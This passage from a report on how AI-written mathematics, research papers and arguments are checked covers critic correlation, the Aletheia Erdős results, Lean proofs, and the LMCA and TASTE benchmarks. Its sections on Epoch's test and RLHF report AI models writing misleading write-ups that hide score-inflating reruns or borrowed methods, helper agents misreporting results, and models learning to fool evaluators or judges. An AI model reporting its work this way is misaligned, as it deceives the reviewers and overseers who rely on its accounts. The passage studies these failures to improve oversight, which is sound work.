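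Shared errors limit voting too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3 percent, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers accept the same false claim. Applied to critics, let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be the shares of flaws that each one misses, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their misses. Then

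P(both miss a flaw) = *m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ*√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)).

The first term is the share of flaws that both critics would miss if their errors were independent, and the second is the share added by correlation. The table below pairs a critic that misses 30 percent of flaws, like the cautious one in the first section's table, with different second critics. Its last column assumes that one draft in five is flawed and that neither critic objects falsely.

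| Second critic | Correlation | Flaws that get through, of 1,000 | Chance that an approved draft is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 300 | 7.0% |
| Misses 30%, independently | 0 | 90 | 2.2% |
| Misses 30%, different model family | 0.26 | 145 | 3.5% |
| Misses 30%, same model family | 0.36 | 166 | 4.0% |
| Misses exactly the same flaws | 1 | 300 | 7.0% |
| Misses 15%, same model family | 0.36 | 104 | 2.5% |

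In this example, choosing a critic from a different family stops 21 more flaws per thousand, while choosing a better critic from the same family stops 62 more. The correlations of 0.26 and 0.36 are averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured across 15 open models, using simple classifiers to predict from each model's activations whether a claim was true. The measured benefit of mixing families was also small. Two models from the same family both accepted 9.8 percent of false claims, compared with 8.9 percent for two models from different families. With another type of classifier, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

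The second reviewer in Song's experiment may likewise have helped through its skill rather than its difference from the first.

Qian suggests giving the models in a group different information or tools, because models with the same prompt and similar knowledge can learn little from one another. Qian's experiments did not test this suggestion.

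## Experts checking AI-written mathematics and research

In new mathematics and research, human specialists may catch mistakes that all the models share, but there are few specialists, and they work more slowly than the models that write the drafts.

### From 700 problems to 13 answers

The website ErdosProblems.com tracks 1,179 problems posed by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős. In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran an AI agent called Aletheia on the 700 that the site then listed as open. Aletheia writes a proof in ordinary mathematical prose, checks it and revises it. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports how many of Aletheia's answers passed each stage of checking.

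| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia's own verifier accepted | 212 |
| Answers that people could definitely call right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct as intended | 13 |
| Apparently new | 4 |

Of the 212 answers, 12 were ambiguous, some because the question was open-ended. Mathematicians found fundamental flaws in 137 of the other 200, or 68.5 percent. So less than a third of the proofs Aletheia accepted as its own were sound, and about one in 15 settled the intended problem.

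The verifier was still useful, because it reduced 700 answers to few enough for people to read. But the team didn't have enough experts to grade the 488 answers the verifier rejected, so its detection rate and the number of correct solutions it rejected are unknown.

The human checking also had two steps. First, graders who mostly weren't specialists in the relevant areas quickly narrowed the pile to 27 candidates. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the graders' judgments noisier. Specialists then carefully checked the 27 and consulted outside experts when a proof was right but might not be new.

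Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's original proof for problem 1051 and disagreed about whether it was correct. At one important point, the proof cited only "standard comparison theorems for linear recurrences" to justify the next step. Four graders thought the details were standard enough to leave out, and the fifth marked the proof incorrect because it wasn't rigorous. Discussion didn't settle the matter, so the team published a proof from another run. The graders disagreed about how much a proof may leave to the reader, though no one had found a false statement. A single reviewer would have given a clear verdict without revealing the disagreement.

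These percentages describe one system in late 2025, and AI mathematics has since improved a great deal. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), OpenAI released its model Astra's results on ten open problems in August 2026, all with proofs that a computer can check.

### A correct answer to the wrong question

Fifty of the 63 technically correct answers solved a problem that Erdős hadn't meant to ask. A misstatement of Fermat's Last Theorem shows how this can happen. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup> when *n* is 3 or more. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, gives a version that mistakenly allows zero. That version is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Pointing this out is a valid answer to the question as written, so a critic who checks only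 the reasoning will find no fault with it, even though it contributes nothing to the question Fermat asked.

Something similar happened with Erdős problem 124 before the DeepMind study began. A flaw in the wording made the solution follow trivially from published results, so the flaw was easy to notice. The mistake in problem 75 was harder to catch. The website had accurately copied the problem from a 1995 paper in which Erdős misstated it, though he stated it correctly in two other papers. Aletheia correctly solved the misstated version, and the solution wasn't trivial. The team learned of the mistake only after consulting outside experts.

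Most of the 50 arose simply because nobody had given Aletheia the website's definitions of technical terms that can have more than one accepted meaning. Better instructions might have prevented many of these answers, so the 50 reflect the prompt as much as the model's mathematical ability.

The slowest part of the project was checking whether each answer addressed the intended problem and whether someone had already published it. At one stage the team counted nine new solutions, but further literature searches reduced this to four. None of the reductions came from an error in the mathematics. The count still causes confusion. For example, *From Solvers to Research* (2026) gives it as five.

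Of the other nine intended answers, five were published solutions that Aletheia had located. It seemed to have worked out the remaining four itself, but people later found them in print. The answer to problem 1089 was an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seemed not to know that they had solved an Erdős problem. Reviewers searched Aletheia's logs and found no sign that it had taken the four directly from the published solutions. They couldn't rule out that it had absorbed the ideas in training, a danger that Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism".

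The experts also judged that none of the four new solutions was substantial enough for a research paper on its own, and that some were at the level of student exercises. A search for errors would not have revealed this, because these judgments concern how hard and important the problems were.

### Research papers by AI agents

Reviewers in mathematics at least agree on what a correct proof is. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions where reviewers also have to judge whether the experiments were worth doing. They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, so that the answers couldn't be found online, and had authors of those papers review what the agents wrote.

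One question was whether a language model's personality traits can be separated and controlled by changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The other was how to raise an alarm when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate on new data. For each question, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own use of the model, and separate computing time for experiments.

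The reviewers saw the finished papers and knew an AI had written them. They spent days on a review, while a conference reviewer might spend a few hours, and scored the papers on a conference's usual scales.

| Criterion | Personality paper | Alarm paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
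| Reviewer's confidence (of 5) | 4 | 5 |

Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the alarm paper, objected most strongly to its reasoning. The agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. The agent also proposed an alarm that used only the model's predictions. This alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes in the data but only 0.60 on real ones, where 0.5 is chance. David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, found the methods bizarre and thought the agent had chosen its results after the fact. He also complained that the writing was too hedged to tell easily what the agent had done.

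Both reviewers praised the agents' reading of the literature and their ability to run large experiments without help. The agents' first ideas also resembled the authors' own, but when those ideas failed on small or hand-picked data, the agents gave them up too quickly.

The agents had received much of this criticism before the experts read their work. They could send drafts to a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper, and to outside AI review tools. The copy never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It pointed out that the failure of six hand-designed measures didn't show that nothing could work, which was also Nguyen's main objection. It also criticized a 40-line passage of arguments against imaginary reviewers.

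The model could find serious faults in a draft it had written, but its reviews listed them among many small ones. The agents treated all the faults as about equally important and mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Finding a fatal fault is of little use if the writer can't tell that it is fatal. One outside tool was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports.

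Kirgis and colleagues don't claim that the AI reviewers were accurate. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. The human reviewers had spent months on their own approach to the same question and might have preferred it. They also co-authored the study, and some of its leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. Running the alarm question again with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced most of the failures, but two questions are still a very small sample.

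### Results that look better in the write-up

A paper can also mislead its reviewers. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models had to invent a better way of training language models. Epoch AI compared the results with SDPO, a human-designed method published too recently for the models to have seen it. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and no internet access.

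On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain. That fell to 15 percent after the researchers adjusted for how much the method slowed training and excluded gains that broke the rules of the task. Fable's method brought no improvement. Both write-ups reported better results than these.

Both models had repeated almost identical training runs, which makes a good score by luck more likely. If a useless method's scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. The models' recorded reasoning showed that they knew the reruns would inflate their scores, but Fable's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described their methods at length without making clear that the methods did little or borrowed heavily from earlier work.

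Owen and Bye note that the write-ups weren't directly untrue, so a critic with only the text would have had no false sentence to find, as with the deletions that every system missed in Litvak's test. The Epoch researchers found the problem because they also had the transcripts and checked the results themselves. Kirgis and colleagues searched their agents' logs for the same kind of deception and found no significant cases. Helper agents misreported results five times, but the main agent caught each error before the final draft.

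A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score in Epoch's test by partly rebuilding SDPO, which it had probably learned in training. It didn't mention SDPO in its write-up, although it had searched the supplied code for that name. As with the Erdős problems, a reviewer had to know the literature to see that the idea wasn't new. Work by newer models still needs such reviews. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

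### Designing a human red team

Ordinary peer review is a poor model for a human red team. Kirgis and colleagues point to two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which separate committees judged the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers the first accepted. Both figures hold if each committee accepts about 25 papers in 100 but only 12 or 13 papers are accepted by both.

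Some of this noise comes from a lack of expertise. Conferences match papers to reviewers automatically and often choose people who don't know the subject well, and NeurIPS doesn't expect even good reviewers to verify every line. Researchers who have worked on the same question for months know where the difficulties are. But they may dislike any approach except their own, so a team should include a specialist with no stake in the question.

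Reviewers may be harsher or more lenient if they know an AI wrote a paper. To guard against this, the organiser can mix AI-written and human-written papers and remove the names. Mixing them also shows whether the reviewers can tell good papers from bad, which the two rejections in the study by Kirgis and colleagues could not show. A reviewer may still recognise dense, heavily hedged prose as a model's. Rewriting every paper in one style would hide the author better, but would also hide real faults in the writing.

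The main constraint is experts' time. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two questions because each review took an expert days. The Erdős team handled 212 answers by having non-specialists filter them first, at the risk of losing good ones. An organiser can measure that loss by also sending the specialists a random sample of the discarded answers.

Pay affects what reviewers report. A flat fee rewards finishing quickly, and a fee for every reported fault rewards inventing some. Paying only for confirmed faults, with more for serious ones and a deduction for false objections, avoids both problems, but someone then has to judge each objection. The developer has incentives too. Kirgis and colleagues warn that a company can submit many AI-written papers to blind review and announce only the accepted ones, so the red team should know how many texts there were and how the company chose among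 them. Before Kirgis and colleagues ran their own experiment, twelve collaborators recorded their predictions, giving the agents a median 30 percent chance of at least a weak accept. Recording these predictions makes it harder to say afterwards that the result was obvious.

Each reviewer should submit a written report before the group discusses the text. Otherwise a confident member may persuade the others to drop a correct objection. Separate reports also make it possible to estimate how much everyone missed. If one reviewer finds *n*₁ real faults, another finds *n*₂, and *m* of these are the same, then

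total number of faults ≈ *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*.

Suppose one reviewer finds 12 faults and another finds 10, with 6 in common. The estimated total is 20. Between them they found 16, so about 4 remain. The formula assumes that the reviewers' misses are independent. If both tend to overlook omissions, they will agree on the obvious faults and the estimate will be too low. The formula is useless once the reviewers have discussed their findings, because their lists are no longer separate.

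Planted errors give another estimate of how many real errors remain. Suppose the organiser plants 10 errors, and the team finds 8 of them along with 12 real ones. If real errors are just as easy to find, there were about 15, and about 3 remain. This estimate is rough because 10 planted errors is a small sample. The team's true detection rate could be anywhere from about 44 to 97 percent, so anywhere from almost none to about 15 real errors could remain.

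Neither the Erdős team nor Kirgis and colleagues planted errors to test their reviewers. Such a test can show that reviewers miss many errors, as when unaided labelers missed most of the planted flaws in Saunders and colleagues' misleading summaries.

### When training targets the reviewer

All of these estimates become less reliable if a developer trains the model to win reviewers' approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested this kind of training on models that answered questions and wrote programs. Training on human approval made evaluators with limited time more likely to approve the models' wrong answers.

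The researchers also tried rewarding the model only for answering a question correctly or writing a program that passed every test. The model became more accurate, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. On the questions, this training didn't reward good explanations, so the explanations were often unconvincing and evaluators chose "unsure". Approval can therefore rise when answers haven't improved and barely change when they have.

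The models in this experiment are now old, and checking an unfamiliar answer in a few minutes is much harder than spending days on a paper in one's own field. But whatever the model's age, training on approval favours mistakes that reviewers miss. The generator in Google DeepMind's debate experiment exploited its model judge in the same way when it had no critic. Planted errors haven't been through this selection, so reviewers may catch most of them and still miss most of the errors that remain in the model's text.

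### Letting a computer check every step

A formal proof removes persuasion from part of the checking process. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively at the level of the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Someone writes the proof in a language such as Lean, and a program verifies every step. Unlike the trained proof verifiers described earlier, this program doesn't estimate whether a step looks right. It would not accept a phrase such as "standard comparison theorems imply", because the writer has to supply the theorem and show that it applies.

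On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Anthropic's Claude, and its 17 million lines of Lean were far more than a team of experts could read. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it correct after checking four things.

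1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Experts in Lean and number theory had already examined this statement, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared the proved theorem with Mathlib's version.
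4. The proof is valid. Several checking programs, by different people and in different programming languages, accepted it. Two of them come with their own proof that they can't accept a false one, assuming standard set theory.

Only the first of these needs a person who understands the mathematics, and here it was unusually easy. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) presented a formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year before anyone had a proof, so nobody could have worded the statement to suit this proof.

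Other statements are much harder to check. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, according to Xena, whose author had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked an important part of them. If a definition were wrong, the computer would still verify the proof, but it would be a proof of something else. The 50 Erdős answers had the same problem, but here it would be in code that fewer people can read.

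A formal proof can also cover less than readers assume. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers, with Lean code for 290 theorems. In about 38 cases, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more, but someone who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily conclude that a computer had checked the whole result. Three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error.

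Feng and colleagues point out that formal proof can't show whether a solution is already in the literature or whether a model has reproduced someone's idea without credit. It also couldn't have saved the two papers that Kirgis and colleagues' reviewers rejected. Lean can verify that a conclusion follows from stated assumptions, but the agents' main mistake was to draw a broad conclusion from a few narrow experiments, and only someone who knew the subject could say how many experiments would have been enough.

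## Rating objections to philosophical and safety arguments

Experiments settle few philosophical questions, and no program can check an informal argument the way Lean checks a proof, so someone has to judge whether an objection to such an argument is any good. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) rated objections by hand and compared models' ratings with their own. The dataset, now called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), covers subjects including decision theory, ethics, politics and risks from AI. In August 2026 it held 560 texts that each defend a position, 1,461 objections to them and 2,140 expert ratings.

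### Why rate objections and not conclusions

Cooper and colleagues call a question conceptual if there is no accessible right answer and no accepted method of finding one, but people can still make progress by weighing arguments. An example is whether humans have free will, as opposed to whether a chemical causes cancer.

The project's premise is that people can judge an argument about such a question more easily than the answer itself, especially when they know the claim the argument responds to. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, roughly the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. Bob might object that consequences aren't all that matters, or that the theory breaks down when total well-being is infinite. People who disagree about utilitarianism can agree that the first objection is more central and the second is harder to dispute. They can also agree that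 the second is nearly irrelevant if Alice has limited her claim to finite cases.

In support, Cooper and colleagues point out that few large philosophical debates have ended, yet both sides often agree that the same arguments are important. This is only modest evidence, because two people can agree that an argument is important but disagree about how much it weakens the position it targets.

### Seven ratings for each objection

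Every rating runs from 0 to 1.

| Rating | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the objection refutes those claims |
| Correctness | What share of the objection is true |
| Clarity | How well a careful reader can pin down what the objection means |
| Dead weight | How much of the text contributes nothing to the objection |
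| Single issue | Whether the objection keeps to one point |
| Overall | How good the objection is, all things considered |

Centrality multiplied by strength gives the share of the position that the objection refutes. If both are 0.5, a reader who had fully accepted the position should lower her confidence to 75 percent. Centrality in the rubric is also based on how far confidence would fall. Suppose a position rests on two independent reasons, each with a 50 percent chance of being true and each enough to establish the conclusion. The conclusion then has a 75 percent chance of being true. Refuting one reason lowers this to 50 percent, a third less, so an objection to that reason alone has a centrality of about a third.

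Raters who give an objection similar overall ratings, the product of centrality and strength, often disagree on the two separate scores. One text in the dataset praises approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, because it lets them vote honestly without thinking about strategy. The objection describes a voter who likes A and B almost equally and hates C. If she is sure that C will lose, she should vote only for A, so she does have to think about strategy. Four experts gave this objection strengths from 0.55 to 0.94, but their overall ratings were all between 0.27 and 0.35. They agreed that the objection is true and does limited damage to the argument, so Cooper and colleagues compare raters using only the product.

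Adding a bad argument to a good objection lowers its correctness but usually not its strength, so an objection that is mostly wrong still gets credit for the one point that works. But the errors can lower the overall rating, and under the rubric a perfect refutation buried in errors and waffle might score only 0.5. An objection gets no credit for pointing out that most philosophers reject a view, or for complaining in general terms that a position's claims are unjustified.

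### An objection that sounds decisive

Many philosophers hold that purely factual claims never imply a claim about what someone ought to do. One text in the dataset tries to refute this with a short argument:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything that Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The text presents both premises as descriptive, one about what a person believes and the other about whether her beliefs are true. The conclusion is a moral claim, and it does follow from them.

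The dataset includes a decisive-sounding but mistaken objection that the argument fails because its first premise already contains an "ought". The premise only reports a belief, so someone who thinks that nobody has any moral obligations can accept it without contradiction, just as an astronomer can accept that some people believe the earth is flat.

A better objection is that the second premise contains a hidden "ought." If everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true, then whenever she believes that someone ought to do something, he ought to do it, which is a moral claim. Someone who denies all obligations can accept the first premise but would then have to reject the second.

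Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, rated the first objection 0.9 overall. The table compares its ratings with those of three experts.

| Rating | Bad objection, Opus 4 | Bad objection, experts | Good objection, experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Strength | 0.9 | 0.00–0.10 | 1.00 |
| Correctness | 1.0 | 0.00–0.20 | 1.00 |
| Clarity | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.90–1.00 |
| Dead weight | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
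| Single issue | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Overall | 0.9 | 0.00–0.05 | 0.95–1.00 |

Opus 4 matched the experts on the criteria that don't depend on whether the objection is right. The bad objection is clear, brief and aimed at the heart of the argument. The model misjudged strength and correctness, even though its written reasoning contained the fact it needed. It noted that the premise is grammatically descriptive, but still claimed that the premise has hidden moral content and called this a well-known fallacy. Cooper and colleagues count this among Opus 4's largest mistakes on the dataset and describe it as a fairly typical case of a model reaching a wrong verdict without much thought.

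### How far the experts agree

To compare two sets of ratings, Cooper and colleagues calculate a distance. If Δ is the difference between the two raters on an item, the distance is

0.5Δ(overall) + 0.2Δ(centrality × strength) + 0.1Δ(clarity) + 0.1Δ(correctness) + 0.05Δ(dead weight) + 0.05Δ(single issue).

When the expert finds an objection too unclear to understand, only clarity and the overall rating count. For the bad objection about Aunt Dahlia, the distance between Opus 4's ratings and those of Emery Cooper, the main rater, is 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.73.

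Three other experts rated some of the same objections as Cooper. The table compares their average distance from her first ratings with that of GPT-5, the best model in the 2025 paper.

| Second expert | Objections in common | Expert's distance from Cooper | GPT-5's distance from Cooper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Linh Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |

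The experts' ratings were only somewhat closer to Cooper's than GPT-5's were. Some of that distance came from the experts rating too quickly. In a separate test on 52 objections, Cooper rechecked her own ratings, and their average distance from the group's final view fell from 0.123 to 0.077. She could also compare them with ratings from the best judge models, but she thought this added little beyond the benefit of rechecking.

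In that test, four to six experts independently rated each objection, then spent seven to eight hours discussing their differences. They were told to change a rating only because of an argument, not because others disagreed. Before the discussion, each expert's ratings differed from the group's final average by a mean of 0.081 to 0.127, and afterwards by 0.058 to 0.069. GPT-5's ratings differed by 0.169. This comparison favours the experts, because their own ratings make up the average and GPT-5 took no part in the discussion.

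Most of the disagreements that were hard to resolve came from differences in interpretation. A vague objection may point toward a good one without stating it, and a rater who already knows the good one can easily read it into the vague one. Cooper and colleagues found this especially common with model-written objections, which sometimes make a correct point and then add an explanation that shows no understanding of it. The experts disagreed about how much credit the correct point deserved. When the position is ambiguous, the rubric gives extra weight to the plausible reading against which the objection is weakest, which makes vague positions harder to attack.

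The experts also disagreed about whether people who hold a position would already have taken a point into account. If someone recommends a policy because of one advantage, the reply that it could have disadvantages gets no credit, because anyone who recommends a policy knows that. A less clear case is a text proposing that the state make every district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary. The objection is that people have a right to choose where they live. A supporter of forced relocation presumably knows that it limits choice, but may not have considered how much that matters. The experts' overall ratings of this objection ranged from 0.13 to 0.70.

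A few disagreements came from differing intuitions. One text argues that only interference by other people can make someone unfree. The objection was that if one person is born without legs and another's government removes his legs at birth, it is odd to call only the second unfree to walk. Three experts rated this objection between 0.70 and 0.78, and Cooper rated it 0.35. Discussion reduced the great majority of large differences in the test to 0.3 or less, but three remained, one of each kind: one over interpretation, one over intuitions and one over what had already been taken into account.

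### How well models judge the objections

The 2025 paper also ranked models by whether they put objections in the same order as experts did. A model that reverses the experts' order for two objections to the same position loses the difference between the experts' overall ratings of them, and a model that rates them equally loses half that difference. Using Cooper's ratings, a model would lose a full point for ranking the bad objection about Aunt Dahlia above the good one, but 0.02 for reversing two objections rated 0.45 and 0.43.

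Random ratings had an average error of 0.173, and GPT-3.5 did little better, at 0.158. Opus 4's error was 0.099 and GPT-5's was 0.080. Judges have improved since. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a 2026 post about the same dataset, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 had an error of 0.050 when it reasoned before rating and 0.065 when it rated immediately. That test was small and used a later version of the data, so the comparison with the 2025 results is rough.

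Epoch AI, which publishes the LMCA results, now defines the score as the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. A perfect judge would score only about 85, because the experts' ratings contain noise that no judge of quality could predict. A model that scored much higher would probably be imitating the raters' quirks. In August 2026, *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reported that the best LMCA scores were still well below 85. It extrapolated from past progress to estimate loosely that scores would start to level off near the ceiling in about a year.

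The Conceptual Reasoning Index in that title is a weighted average of three tests, with LMCA counting for 60 percent. Another 20 percent comes from ACCoRD, which checks whether a model's stated beliefs are consistent. For example, a model shouldn't rate two claims as more likely to be true together than either is alone. The last 20 percent comes from DTBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about decisions that involve predictions of a model's own behaviour or dealings with copies of itself.

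The best model in August 2026, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 on the index, where the estimated ceiling is about 91. This score isn't comparable to LMCA's ceiling of 85, because the other two tests can raise the total. One of them, DTBench, is nearly solved, and Claude Fable 5 answered 98 percent of its questions correctly. The two tests can contribute at most 40 points to the index, so Opus 5 must have scored at least 56 on LMCA.

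### Training a judge to reject worthless objections

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an attempt to improve a model's ratings by training it on the experts' ratings. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 3.6-27B, a mid-sized open model, to rate an objection with a single digit and no written reasoning. They calculated the model's rating as the average of the digits from 0 to 9, weighted by the probability it gave to each. Training moved those probabilities toward the expert's rating. The researchers ran the training five times, each time holding back a different part of the data for testing.

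In one of these tests, 100 of the objections were close to worthless, with an expert rating of 0.1 or less. The table shows how the model rated them.

| Worthless objections | Number | Average rating before training | Rated at least 0.9 before training | Rated at least 0.9 after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by models | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Written by people | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

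Before training, the model was a poor judge of both human-written and model-written objections, but it gave top marks to 29 percent of the worthless model-written ones and 10 percent of the worthless human-written ones (about 17 objections against 4). Fluent, confident prose may have raised the ratings, but the post also gives a more mundane explanation. When Cooper and colleagues added model-written objections to the dataset, they first had judge models rate a large number of them, then chose mainly from those that the judges disagreed on or rated highly. The worthless ones in the dataset were therefore partly selected for fooling judges, while human-written ones were mostly added in other ways. The researchers consider this selection fairly weak, and nobody chose the items to fool this particular model. Even so, the difference is based on few objections and can't show how much more convincing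 bad model-written objections are in general.

The ranking error, which depends only on the order of the ratings, also fell in all five tests. This is better evidence of improvement than the fall to 0 percent, which a judge could achieve by lowering every rating. Training closed about half of the gap between the original model and Opus 4.8. With twelve passes through the training data instead of three, the error in one test fell from 0.111 before training to 0.053.

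A judge could also improve by learning to recognise who wrote an objection. In the 2025 release, model-written objections were mostly weak, and long objections written by the researchers were almost always strong. The raters couldn't see who wrote an objection, but they could often guess. To check for such shortcuts, the researchers tested the trained judge on reworded objections. It kept its advantage, so it hadn't just memorised wording. The researchers acknowledge that it could still rely on superficial features that survive rewording. Results on Mandarin translations were mixed after three training passes, and two of the five judges did worse than before training. Longer training brought a clear improvement in the one case the researchers tried.

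Nobody has yet shown that the judge can be used to train a better critic. The researchers suggest using it as a reward, but they expect a model would exploit the judge's weaknesses, as the generator did in Google DeepMind's debate experiment when there was no critic.

### Choosing between research proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested a related judgment, deciding which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that existing safety tests don't cover. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each. They first scored alone, then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. The schedule allowed about six minutes to read each proposal and four to discuss it.

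Researchers disagreed far more about proposals than the LMCA raters did about objections. At first, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's only 53 percent of the time, where chance would give 50 percent. After discussion, the figure was 49 percent. Agreement was higher for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence, at 59 percent before discussion and 68 percent after. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence, after discussion. They also limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

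For many pairs, no second researcher had scored both proposals. To estimate human performance, Baig and colleagues randomly picked a score for each proposal from researchers who hadn't discussed it with the first researcher. The proposal with the higher score matched the first researcher's choice 77 percent of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, the figure was 83 percent.

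The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of the pairs. Nearly all the others, including Opus 5, the best model on the Conceptual Reasoning Index, scored close enough to chance that they might have been guessing. Each score is uncertain by about 10 points either way because there were so few pairs. The researchers also had an advantage, because the 77 percent comes from comparing people who had each discussed the proposals with a colleague, while every model judged alone.

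The models did poorly partly because they often focused on how well a proposal answered its question, though they and the researchers had been told not to. Judging by the models' explanations, this drove 42 percent of their choices between proposals written for the same question. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy on these 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. Fable 5 was right on 69 percent of the 74 pairs that came from different questions. If that figure and the 60 percent overall come from the same runs, it was right on only about 4 of the other 18, much worse than guessing.

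Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48 percent at low reasoning effort to 60 percent at maximum effort. It was the only model that improved with effort both when comparing two proposals and when scoring them one at a time.

### Whose judgment the scores measure

A low score on either benchmark shows that a model disagrees with a few people, who might be wrong. Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of LMCA's 1,461 objections, and the number of ratings implies that more than half have no second rater. All six raters in the 2025 release either wrote the paper or appear in its acknowledgments. In TASTE, the label on each pair comes from one researcher, and the people who confirmed it belonged to the same group of ten, recruited through two organisations. Agreement within such a group may reflect shared training or taste. Models can also exploit the raters' tastes. When Baig and colleagues showed models examples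 of earlier ratings, the models often tried to work out which techniques particular researchers liked.

The objection is weakest where a rating rests on a reason that anyone can check. Readers don't have to trust the experts to see that reporting Aunt Dahlia's belief isn't the same as endorsing it. Cooper and colleagues also describe a case where raters largely agreed on an objection's strength despite holding opposite views about its conclusion. The premise of the dataset predicts this agreement. But ratings between about 0.2 and 0.8, which many ordinary objections receive, are less reliable. Raters sometimes differed by up to 0.3 in that range without being able to say why.

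The objection is more serious for TASTE, because choosing a proposal is closer to judging a conclusion. Baig and colleagues analysed the recorded discussions and attributed 17 percent of disagreements to one researcher misreading the text and 9 percent to one not knowing earlier work. Discussion can fix those mistakes. Another 23 percent came from different expectations about how a technique would work, and 21 percent from different views of how to weigh importance, novelty and the chance of success. A model that disagrees with the majority on those questions hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

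Experimental results can be used for scoring instead of raters' judgments. *TasteVal* (2026) had models and 24 experts choose experiments for AI research tasks, used the same coding agent to program both groups' experiments, and scored the choices by how well the experiments turned out. The human standard on each task is the best attempt by any expert. A model could do well on such a test and still disagree with the researchers in TASTE. But many safety questions have no result that can be measured within a few days.

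Proposals can also be compared with the work of a whole research community. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six models write proposals from the literature available in 2025, then compared them with what researchers in the same areas published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This method no longer depends on ten people, but it favors fashionable ideas, and a brilliant proposal that nobody else had thought of would score badly.

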